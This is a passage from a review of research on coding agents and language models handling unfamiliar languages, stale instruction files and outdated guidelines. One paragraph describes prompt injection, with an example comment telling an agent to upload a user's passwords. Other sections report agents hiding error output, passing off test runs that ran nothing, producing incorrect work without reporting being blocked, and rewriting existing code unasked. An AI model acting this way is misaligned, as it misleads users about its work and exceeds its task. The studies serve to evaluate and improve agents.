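A model given a new Python function is still working in a language it can already use well. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) removes that advantage by using five esoteric languages, which people designed as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight symbols, which programs use to move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The models' training data probably included these languages, but GitHub has at least 340 times as many projects labelled Python as projects labelled with any one of them.

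The benchmark has 80 ordinary problems, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list. The best models solved all of them in Python. When they had to use one of the esoteric languages, with its full documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 6.2%. Three worked examples raised the highest score to 8.8%. Letting the models see the result of running their code and try again, up to five times, raised it to 11.2%.

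Coding agents did far better on the same problems. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents a workspace where they could edit files and run code as often as they liked. They could submit each solution up to three times. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in four of the languages combined and in Brainfuck alone.

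| Model | Four languages | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.4 was also in the earlier study, where it solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any language. Running code was a large part of the difference, but the strongest agents also avoided writing Brainfuck themselves. Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed. Python let it name memory cells and reuse working pieces.

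When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6. So even the best agents had not become good at writing the language directly.

A written description of the method hardly helped weaker agents. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the description, but 64 with a small library of Python code for generating Brainfuck. With the library, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. Liu and colleagues similarly found that, for functions, a prose explanation helped much less than code the model could imitate.

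Esoteric languages are designed to be hard, so the scores don't measure unfamiliarity alone. Form, a language that particle physicists use for very long formulas, is a more practical case. Some of its rules would surprise a programmer. For example, it has no built-in function for differentiation, and a line that appears to add to an expression can replace it.

*LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) tested open models with up to 756 billion parameters on 100 Form tasks. Without documentation, none of the models' programs ran. With the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide in the prompt, the best of these models produced the expected output in 5.6% of the 89 tasks where the output could be checked. The models got only one attempt, and some instructions allowed other valid outputs. An agent with the whole manual and a working copy of Form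 would have a much better chance.

*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent built for this situation. It can view a manual's outline, open a section, search the text and test its own code. The search matches meaning rather than exact words, because the manual for an unfamiliar language may use unexpected terms for a loop or a list.

### Familiar symbols with new meanings

If a library changes what a function does but keeps its name, the model has to attach a new meaning to a familiar name. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave 11 models short programs in a simplified form of C and formal rules for how each symbol works. The models had to work out the final values of the variables.

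The rules came in three versions. In the standard version, every symbol had its usual meaning. In the swapped version, familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so `+` subtracted and `-` added. In the new-symbol version, characters from an ancient Caucasian script replaced the usual symbols and keywords. A model that relied only on the supplied rules would do equally well on all three.

| Model | Standard | New symbols | Swapped |
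|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 89 | 59 | 2 |

Swapped meanings were harder than completely new symbols for all of these models, and much harder for most. In a separate test, most models matched almost every rule, including the swapped ones, to its description in plain English, so misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain the difference. The models could identify the new rule and still apply the old one while working through a program.

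How the rules were written also had a large effect on some models. The results in the table are for a notation that breaks each calculation into very small steps. With a coarser notation, QwQ 32B rose from 7% to 71% on the swapped version, while o3-mini fell from 63% to 41%.

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with longer programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% with standard rules, 47% with new symbols and 39% with swapped symbols.

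The experiment resembles a silent change more closely than the tests of renamed functions do because, as in the pandas 3.0 example, the code stayed the same and only its meaning changed. The results suggest that a model could read about a silent change, describe it correctly and then reason about the code as if the change had not happened. However, no library would swap addition and subtraction, and predicting what a program does is a different task from writing one.

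Current models seem to handle altered rules much better. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) tested five models in November 2026 on two small languages with unfamiliar symbols. One also inverts conditions, so a loop continues while its condition is false. A model had to predict the outputs of two equivalent programs and got credit only if both predictions were right. The table shows the percentage of pairs predicted correctly, out of 100 for each language.

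| Model | Unfamiliar symbols | Inverted conditions as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96 | 93 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 96 | 91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83 | 73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72 | 55 |

Inverted conditions lowered every score, though only slightly for the best models. The models also had to list the rules they applied at each step. For Opus 5.5, agreement between this list and the real execution fell from 99.8% to 76.9%, though most of its final answers were right. A model can therefore produce a correct output without correctly reporting the new rules.

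Wang and colleagues also asked whether the two programs in each pair were equivalent, which they always were. Opus 5.5 answered correctly 99% of the time in the first language and 83% of the time in the one with inverted conditions. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy fell from 91% to 66%. This question is harder because the answer has to hold for every possible input.

The experiment doesn't swap the meanings of familiar symbols, so it doesn't repeat the hardest condition from 2025. Running the code would expose many of these mistakes, but the model can't do that in either experiment.

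### Documentation compared with retraining

Retraining is the main alternative to putting documents in the context. CodeUpdateArena, a 2025 benchmark, uses invented changes to functions to test whether editing a model's weights can teach it new APIs. RustEvo, also from 2025, covers changes in the programming language Rust, and Ashik and colleagues cite a gain of up to 13.5% on it from fetching documentation for functions that models hadn't seen. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two tasks for each function and testing it on a third. After ten passes through the training data, it solved 97.4% of the training tasks but only 19.5% of the new ones without documentation. The original model solved 65.6% of the new tasks with documentation. With documentation, the trained model solved 74.6%, and a model trained on other functions solved almost as many,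 73.1%. Most of the benefit of training therefore came from using documentation better, which didn't require examples of the function being tested.

Training had a clearer advantage when models had to learn a whole language. Chargeishvili fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 4,633 examples, which took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. The model was given no documentation, and 83.0% of its programs for the 100 Form tasks ran. It produced the expected output in 18.0% of the tasks that could be checked, compared with 5.6% for the best of the larger models with the partial guide. Zhang and colleagues trained models on examples the models had written themselves, which improved results on their two libraries by 13.5 to 31.7 points over untrained models without documentation.

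Such training has to be repeated when the library or language changes again. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) cites several studies in which repeated updates damaged what a model had learned before. One round may do little damage; Chargeishvili's model lost at most 2.6 points on two general tests. Editing only a few weights takes less computation, and *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) compares ten ways of doing this to correct deprecated calls. Both training and editing require access to the weights, but anyone who can write a prompt can add a page of documentation and replace it after the next release.

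## Handling project documents that are themselves out of date

Putting documentation in the context helps only if the documentation is right. A page that nobody updates after a change can be wrong while the code around it is correct. Vercel's tests showed that a correct instruction file can help a great deal, but these files are a particular risk because agents load them in every session, even when they are outdated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls them "authoritative by placement" because their position gives them weight whether or not anyone has checked them recently.

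### How often instruction files are wrong

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, found possibly stale references in the instruction files of 82 out of 356 public repositories (23.0%). A repository is a project's files together with their history. Treude and Baltes used a program designed to check READMEs, the introductory pages that people read. The program collected the names of functions, files and libraries from each instruction file, then searched for them in the code from when the file was new and in the current code. A name counted as stale if it appeared in the older code but not in the current code.

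Most affected repositories had only one or two stale names, and 1.27% of all the names were stale. When one researcher inspected 50 of the flagged names, 32 were genuine errors. Many of the other 18 were ordinary English words that had once appeared in the code. The check also missed any name added to an instruction file after its first version. Because the check could both overcount and undercount stale names, Treude and Baltes call the 23.0% "a feasibility signal rather than a precise prevalence".

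Developers also seem to revise these files rarely. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 441 private repositories from 27 companies. In about 14 months of data from the 196 repositories that had adopted AI configuration files, 73.8% of those files were never modified after being added. The files included settings, agent definitions and skills as well as instruction files. An unmodified file isn't necessarily stale, especially if it is only a few weeks old.

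A much larger count is more reassuring. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, extracted 41,090 mentions of file and folder paths from instruction files in 3,346 public projects. Their program couldn't find 5.3% of them, but many were examples or files that the project generates later. After checking a sample by hand, they estimate that 2.2% of the mentions were wrong, similar to their 3.5% estimate for READMEs. Developers or their agents had fixed 61% of the paths that went stale, mostly in the same commit (a saved set of changes) that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

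*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) reports that in an October 18 snapshot of very popular repositories, 71% of the 269 instruction files that named paths had at least one path that didn't exist. This figure looks much worse, but it is a share of files, not paths, and nobody determined which missing paths were real errors. The program that checked the paths also looked for bare file names only in the top folder or beside the instruction file, so it missed files deeper in the project. A stricter count lowered the share to 61%.

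Even a small error rate can affect many tasks. The same paper gives a simple model in which a task relies on *k* pieces of project knowledge, each with an independent probability *s* of being stale. The probability that at least one is stale is

$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

If 2.2% of paths are missing, as in Ghimire and Damian's sample, and errors are independent, a task that relies on five paths has a 10.5% chance that at least one is missing. But errors aren't independent, since 72% of projects in that sample had no missing paths. The risk is therefore lower in most projects and higher in a few.

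### When the file and the code follow different conventions

An outdated convention, unlike a wrong file path, still produces working code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (October 2026), Xu and Wu tested how agents handle outdated conventions. They built 40 Python projects whose instruction file prescribed one convention while the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for messages where the code used Python's logging library.

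Claude Code and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project. In half of the 320 runs, Xu and Wu also put a sentence in the user's instruction file, which applies to all the user's projects. The sentence gave the existing code precedence over the project's file.

| Result | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
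| Runs that passed the project's own tests | 89.4% | 100% |
| Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

When the sentence was absent, the agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code told the user about the conflict in its final reply in 79 of its 80 runs, but it still mostly followed the file.

Codex CLI did more damage because it sometimes changed existing code to match the file. The project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. These were the only failures in the table, where 143 of 160 runs (89.4%) passed, so Claude Code passed the tests every time, even though most of its new code used the outdated convention.

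Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, had found the same preference in August. They gave agents a written coding standard that contradicted the project's code, and the agents followed the standard in all 39 trials. The agents followed it even when it required worse practice, such as calculating money in decimals that can be slightly off rather than in whole cents, so good judgement about code doesn't fully explain the result.

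### Why an instruction outranks the code

Xu and Wu attribute this behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. The agent program loads the instruction file and passes it to the model as an instruction. The code arrives as tool output, because the agent has to use a tool to read it. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output.

This ranking is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that a model will read. For example, a comment in a downloaded file could contain a command to upload the user's passwords, and an agent that obeyed everything it read would do so. However, the ranking also places ordinary code below instruction files, so an outdated line in an instruction file can override code that shows how the project works.

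The explanation is plausible, but the wording of the guidance also matters. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on adding a function to a small web program whose existing code returned task numbers as integers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't return them as text in any of 15 runs when the task description included a code example that did, but it followed a written rule that explicitly took precedence over the existing code in all 15 runs.

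Across two models and two such choices, the written rule worked in 59 of 60 runs and the example in 38. Both came from the user, so the ranking of sources can't explain the difference. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the standard prevailed in their experiment because of its authority, because it was prose and not code, or because of the order in which the agents read things.

If Xu and Wu are right about the cause, their sentence works because it is also an instruction. It doesn't change the model's training or weaken the defence against hidden commands in general. But it tells the agent to copy conventions from whatever code is in the project, which could matter if some of that code came from an untrusted source.

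### If the document is newer than the code

Xu and Wu tested their sentence only in projects where the file was out of date. A team may also write down a new convention before updating the old code, and then the file is right. Nobody seems to have tested the sentence in that case, but other studies suggest it would do harm.

Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use other parts or outside libraries. They confirmed that code already broke 33 of these rules on the day they were written. In 26 of those cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. Their program found only four rules that the code followed at first and broke later.

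Some of the broken rules described changes in progress. One file told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because the team was removing it. The project contained 132 such imports when somebody wrote the rule and 74 at the time of the study. An agent that followed the code over the file would probably copy the remaining imports and make the team's work harder.

Agents already handle this case well without Xu and Wu's sentence. Zhu and colleagues tested it in four open-source projects by adding a rule for a new response format to the instruction file, while all the relevant code still used the old format. None of the 120 runs without the rule used the new format, compared with 117 of the 120 runs with it, all of which also passed the tests.

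A rough calculation shows when the sentence would be worth using. Suppose the file is the outdated source in a share *q* of conflicts, and that agents favour the file or the code at the same rates as in Xu and Wu's experiment, whichever is right. Suppose also that the 8.6% of choices that didn't follow the code despite the sentence all followed the file. The sentence then leads to more correct choices if

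$$0.914q + 0.086(1-q) > 0.042q + 0.901(1-q)$$

This is true if *q* is above about 0.48, or above 0.51 if none of the remaining 8.6% followed the file. So the sentence helps if the file is the outdated source in more than about half of the conflicts. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but following an abandoned logging convention is probably less serious than adding code that depends on a library the team is about to delete.

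The sentence should therefore work better for some kinds of content than others. If a file names a folder that doesn't exist, the file is almost certainly wrong. But when code conflicts with a rule about which code may use which library, Ghimire and Damian's results suggest that the code is usually the older of the two.

A narrower instruction could tell agents to trust the repository for facts such as paths and versions, but to follow the file when writing new code. It could also tell them to leave existing code alone unless the task requires a change, which might have prevented Codex CLI's rewrites. It still wouldn't solve the `print` example, because an abandoned convention and a newly adopted one can have the same wording. The agent would need some other sign of whether the team has dropped the convention or just adopted it.

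### Three stale lines from real projects

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied outdated paths instead of conventions. Their study, from November 2026, used one stale line from each of three real projects:

- pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code, had a command for running a group of tests. The tests had moved to another folder in July.
- cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, had a description of where to find a certain piece of code, which had moved to another file.
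- aghub, a Rust project, had a procedure for adding a component. The folder it named no longer existed.

Developers had edited all three instruction files after the lines became stale (13 times in cog's case) without correcting those lines. A recent edit is therefore weak evidence that everything in a file is current.

Mehtiyev and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 a total of 22 bugs to fix, using Claude Code. They repeated each task with the stale line, with a corrected line and with no line, for 732 runs in all. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

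| Stale line | Left in place | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents used a stale line when it was relevant to their task. Every pyflow task ended by running tests, so nearly every run used the old test command. None of the cog tasks required the code that had moved, so the cog result doesn't show that a wrong location is harmless in general.

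For aghub, 39 of 40 runs went to the old folder when the bug report described the problem only vaguely. When the report named the faulty function and gave its current location, 16 of 40 still did, and 12 of those 16 were Sonnet runs.

### A test command that ran no tests

The pyflow command failed in a way that was easy to miss. Agents often shorten a command's output to save context. A shortened test command might look like this:

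```bash
pytest tests/ifds | tail -5
```

Here `pytest` runs the tests in a folder, and `tail -5` shows only the last five lines of the result. With the old folder gone, the following happened:

1. `pytest` found no tests and ended with an error.
2. The vertical bar passed its output on to `tail`, which printed the last lines without any trouble.
3. The shell, the program that runs such commands, reported only whether the last part had succeeded. That was `tail`, so it reported success.
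4. Claude Code didn't mark the command as failed.

In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, the agent made at least one call that ran no tests. Claude Code didn't flag any of these calls as errors. In every Sonnet run, the first such call printed a message that the folder was missing and that no tests had run. Haiku often added an option that discards error output, which hid the message.

In 19 of its 40 runs with the stale command, Sonnet's first check after fixing the bug ran no tests, which never happened with the corrected command. If Sonnet had stopped after that check, it could have delivered an untested fix that appeared to be tested.

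The agents nearly always recovered after using an old path. In 130 of the 133 runs where this happened in pyflow or aghub, they then found the current path or ran the right tests, after a median of two more calls. They usually did so by searching the repository. Across all three versions of the instruction files, the agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs (98.9%).

With the stale command, Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls per run, about a third more than the 5.8 it made with the corrected command. This result is exploratory and would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show a difference. For aghub, the stale line seemed to add about two calls for each model when the bug report was vague, and almost none when the report named the function.

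In four of the eight pyflow tasks, Sonnet produced an identical patch in all 15 runs, whatever the instruction file contained, so examining the finished code would not have revealed the problem.

No agent corrected the stale line in its instruction file, or suggested correcting it, in any of the 732 runs. Agents used an old path in 133 runs and mentioned the mismatch in their final reply in only 21 of those. The task was to fix a bug, so leaving the file alone was reasonable, but the next agent will have to work around the same stale line.

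### Why the two studies found different effects

Stale files changed most of the code that agents wrote in Xu and Wu's study but hardly affected the outcome in Mehtiyev and colleagues' study. The main reason for the difference is probably that agents can discover a wrong path by trying to use it, whereas following an outdated convention causes no error. If a folder is missing, the agent can tell that the file is wrong and can usually find the right folder by searching. But a program that prints its messages still runs, even if the rest of the project logs them. Library changes differ in a similar way, since some raise errors and others don't, although the pyflow example shows that shortening the output can hide an error.

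The tasks also differed. Xu and Wu's agents had to write a new feature, so the convention directly affected their code. Mehtiyev and colleagues' agents were fixing small bugs, and the stale line mainly affected how they found or tested the code.

The two studies also measured different things. If Xu and Wu had checked only whether the tests passed, they would have found nothing wrong with Claude Code's work. Mehtiyev and colleagues similarly note that looking only at the bug fixes would have hidden the wasted calls.

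The difference in tasks may also explain why Claude Code mentioned the conflict so often in one study and so rarely in the other. A conflict over how to write the new code is relevant to the finished work, but a missing folder no longer matters once the agent has found the right one. Sonnet's behaviour on pyflow supports this. When the bug report named the function, Sonnet usually encountered the missing test folder while checking its fix, and it mentioned the problem in 17 of 20 runs. When the report was vague, it encountered the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned it in none of 20 runs.

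### Keeping instruction files correct

Correcting a stale line works better than deleting it. After Mehtiyev and colleagues deleted the aghub line, agents still went to the old folder in 20 of 80 runs, because they guessed its location from the way the project was organised. Sonnet made 7.8 calls per run whether the stale pyflow command was left in or deleted.

Mohammadi and colleagues found the same order for coding conventions. They compared a correct standard, no standard and a wrong standard in projects whose code already showed the better convention. Agents chose that convention 100% of the time with the correct standard, 33% with none and 0% with the wrong one. Deleting a wrong line is therefore better than leaving it in place, even if nobody knows what should replace it.

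The 33% is surprisingly low, since the agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments almost always copied existing code if it was consistent. The difference may be because the task description in most of those experiments told agents to follow the project's conventions. Such a general instruction might make deletion more effective, but neither study tested this.

Separating descriptions from rules would also help, because they require different checks. A description says what the project is like now, such as where the tests are. A script can check whether the paths in a description exist, and Treude and Baltes' method can run automatically whenever the code changes. People still have to review the results, since a missing path may be only an example. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes another method, which stores a hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents) of the material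 a document covers. If the hash changes, somebody should review the document.

A rule describes how new code should look, so a mismatch with old code doesn't show that the rule is wrong. Ghimire and Damian recommend labelling which rules are goals and stating the current exceptions and the direction of change. For example, an entry could say that new code must not use MUI, that older screens still use it, and that the team is replacing it. They also recommend enforcing important rules with a linter, a program that checks code for forbidden patterns, so that compliance doesn't depend only on the agent.

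Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest several safeguards for test commands, none of which they tested. An agent program could warn about missing paths when it loads an instruction file, and an agent could treat "no tests ran" as a failure. The shell setting `pipefail` makes a chain of commands fail if any part fails. It would have exposed the error in the example above, but it wouldn't restore an error message the agent had chosen to discard.

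Agents should also report conflicts, preferably with a proposed correction, and may need an explicit instruction to do so. In 22 of its 120 aghub runs, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of the instruction file in its final reply, often adding that it had left them alone because they weren't part of the bug. How readily agents report problems also varies by model. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld information a task required, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight runs, while GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did and produced incorrect work instead.

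An agent's warning about outdated documentation is more useful if it comes before the agent acts on it. In *Agents will find your docs. Have you checked if they're still right?*, Yohannan (2026) describes a case where she got no warning. She was reviewing the setup instructions for CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software, when Claude loaded a CircleCI skill that she had forgotten was installed. The skill's instructions were to create an organisation account at a web address that didn't exist, although CircleCI's command-line tool could already create one. She recognised the mistake because she knew the company's products well, and the team responsible fixed the skill after she reported it.

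## Handling outdated textbooks, guidelines and reference works

An answer based on a superseded recommendation in a medical guideline can read just as well as a current one, and it causes no error, unlike a web address that doesn't exist, which fails as soon as somebody tries it. Software can also change without causing an error, but a guideline has no program that can be tested to reveal the change.

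*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. She isn't obese under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, because her BMI is below 25, but under its 2024 guideline her waist measurement confirms excess body fat, and she has clinical obesity.

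A reader can find out in several ways that the 2022 rule is obsolete, but a model may receive only the passage a search system extracted from the document.

| Sign | Whether a model can see it in a retrieved passage |
|---|---|
| Edition or date | Only if the search system keeps it with the text |
| A later guideline | Not in the old passage, which predates it |
| A retraction | Only if someone has marked that copy |
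| Disagreement among sources | Only if the search returns more than one of them |

### What models remember of changed guidance

Guan and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about changes between successive guidelines from the same organisation. The options included the new recommendation, the old one and "I do not know". From memory, GPT-5 chose the new recommendation 70.7% of the time and the old one 15.1%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, chose the old one 25.3% of the time.

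These figures may understate the problem, because every question named the guideline and its year, which patients rarely do. The question format may also have helped the models. According to *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), models tested on the evolveQA benchmark often gave outdated answers in their own words even though they picked the current answer from a list.

Sometimes the older guidance is the right answer. For example, a doctor reviewing a decision from 2023 has to know what the guideline said then. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in their questions to that of the older guideline, GPT-5 answered only 37.7% correctly. They also asked models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in 3.6% of cases, and its answers followed no consistent pattern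 in 78.2%.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) uses reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once and changed its conclusion on 512 of them. In 2011, for example, it called for larger studies of whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 it had concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small.

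Eight models, all released by January 2025, classified each claim as supported by the evidence, refuted by it or lacking sufficient evidence. They gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time, which Vladika and colleagues interpret as reliance on outdated knowledge. But random guessing among three verdicts would give the outdated one a third of the time, and the models' scores against the current verdicts were also close to chance. The results are therefore better evidence that the models hadn't learned these reviews than that they relied on old ones.

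### When a search returns an old passage

An old source can also mislead a model that already knows the current answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a 40-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies.

They first asked each question without a source and kept those the model answered correctly. They then added one sentence with the old recommendation and its year, and counted how many answers became wrong. In one version, they simply presented the sentence as retrieved documentation. In another, they called it the "most current" documentation and told the model to follow it over prior knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong for two small models.

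| Field | Qwen2.5 7B, neutral | Qwen2.5 7B, told to follow | Llama 3.1 8B, neutral | Llama 3.1 8B, told to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 36 | 76 | 30 | 66 |
| Law | 44 | 62 | 17 | 20 |
| Software | 29 | 35 | 16 | 29 |
| Platform policy | 41 | 54 | 15 | 42 |

The neutral columns are closer to an ordinary search. The others partly measure whether models follow a misleading instruction, although developers do write similar instructions. In its successful `AGENTS.md` file, Vercel told agents to prefer the file's documents to their training, which is good advice only while the documents are current.

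Software answers changed less often than medical ones, particularly when the prompt included an instruction to follow the document. The ability to run code can't explain this, because the models answered every question in two or three sentences of prose.

Llama 3.1 70B shows how much depends on which source the search finds:

- With no source, it answered 64 of the 87 medical questions correctly.
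- With the old source and the instruction to follow it, 58 of those 64 answers became wrong.
- With the current source and the same instruction, it answered all 87 correctly.

A model like this might correctly diagnose the Korean patient from memory and then change its answer after reading the 2022 guideline.

GPT-5.5, from April 2026, did not do much better. It could give nearly all the current answers, but it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one old document. The paper doesn't specify which prompt this test used, so the rate could be much lower under a neutral prompt.

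A search may also return both the current and the outdated version. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 10,000 questions about facts that had changed on Wikipedia. The next table compares two kinds of prompt, each with three passages. Both kinds included one passage with the current fact, but one kind added two irrelevant passages and the other added one outdated and one irrelevant passage.

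| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 81.1 | 4.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 66.9 | 4.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2 | 54.5 | 4.1 | 19.9 |

In the remaining cases the model gave no definite answer. So an outdated passage did far more harm than an irrelevant one, even when the right answer was also in the prompt. Models also gave more wrong answers when the search returned only an outdated passage than when it returned nothing useful, because they were more likely to reply "I don't know" without a relevant passage.

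### Whether dates and labels help

The prompts in HoH included today's date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prioritise the most current information, but the order of the passages still changed the results. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen2.5 7B was right 42% of the time when the current one came first and 70% when it came last, so no single order suits every model.

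Ahmed and colleagues tested dates more directly on 50 reversed recommendations. They showed each model the same old recommendation twice, once with the current date set to a time when it still applied and once with a later date when it no longer did. A model that used the dates well would switch from the old answer to the new one. With dates alone, Qwen2.5 72B switched in 6 of 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 and Llama in at least 47. Smaller models improved much less.

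The models did poorly when given only dates, partly because a guideline's publication date doesn't show whether it has been replaced. A guideline from 2019 may still be valid in 2026. If the guideline's end date is stated, the model only has to compare two dates, but someone has to find the end date first.

*Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) proposes a label of this kind for documents that agents read. Its example is a procedure for handling technical incidents that a team verified in August 2026, with a `stale_after` date in February 2027. That date is a guess about when the procedure will need another check, and a new policy could make the procedure wrong much sooner.

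Recognising that a source is outdated doesn't always stop a model from using it. In a separate test by Ahmed and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but its judgement was poor, as it also wrongly gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When given an outdated recommendation and told to follow it, the model still answered 35 of 53 questions incorrectly.

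A search system can also use dates to filter documents before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents by a score with three parts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{similarity} + \text{recency}}{2} + \frac{\text{replacement}}{10}$$

Similarity measures how closely the document matches the question. Recency rises from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about one document replacing another, and 0 otherwise. In a collection running from 2000 to 2025, the 2024 Korean guideline would have a recency of 0.96 and the 2022 one 0.88, which gives the newer guideline an advantage of only 0.04. If neither contained replacement wording, the old guideline would rank first whenever its similarity score was more than 0.08 higher. The formula is better at removing decades-old advice than at choosing between consecutive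 editions.

With this ranking and accurate dates, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in law and medicine. For GPT-4o on legal questions, it fell from 70% to 61%. With wrong dates, the system never chose the current document. In HoH, favouring new pages reduced how often an outdated page was among the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced how often the current page appeared, from 87% to 70%.

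A page's collection date, when a system fetched its copy, doesn't show whether the content is current, because an old page fetched today has a recent collection date. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa et al., 2026) gave models an old and a new version of the same Wikipedia page, each with its correct revision date. One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on July 16, 2025. The old page named the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the new one named the Boston Bruins.

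Oh and colleagues gave the old and new versions different collection dates, one matching the date in the question and the other a day later, then swapped the dates. Five open models were 38 to 51 points less accurate when the old version had the matching date than when the new version did. Telling the models to ignore collection dates barely helped. Swapping dates far from the one in the question had much less effect.

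GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects on 128 of these pages. This is encouraging because both are close to today's best models. But the prompt always included excerpts from the newer version of the page, with its correct revision date, so the test doesn't show whether these models would treat an old guideline as possibly outdated if a search returned it without the newer version.

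### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers they no longer consider reliable, but old copies stay in circulation. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models had no internet access. When asked directly whether each paper had been retracted, they missed 82% to 88% of the retractions.

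When a model did report a retraction, its explanation was often wrong. Gemma 3 attributed one superconductivity retraction to fabricated data, but according to the official notice, the paper had misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing. When given full, unretracted articles, the models falsely claimed a retraction in only about 0.1% of the answers that followed the requested format. In one of these false claims, a model invented a complete retraction notice from the wrong journal.

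A label in the text worked far better. Three papers in the comparison set happened to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that an explicit statement works better than a clue the model has to interpret.

Models need the retraction label even when they read the paper critically. When Thelwall asked the same models whether published papers contained clear errors in their methods, the models usually answered yes, and Gemma did so for more than 95% of papers. Checking papers against a list of retractions would be more reliable, much as yul checks library versions against a package registry. Thelwall didn't test models that could search for such a list.

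### What replaces running the code

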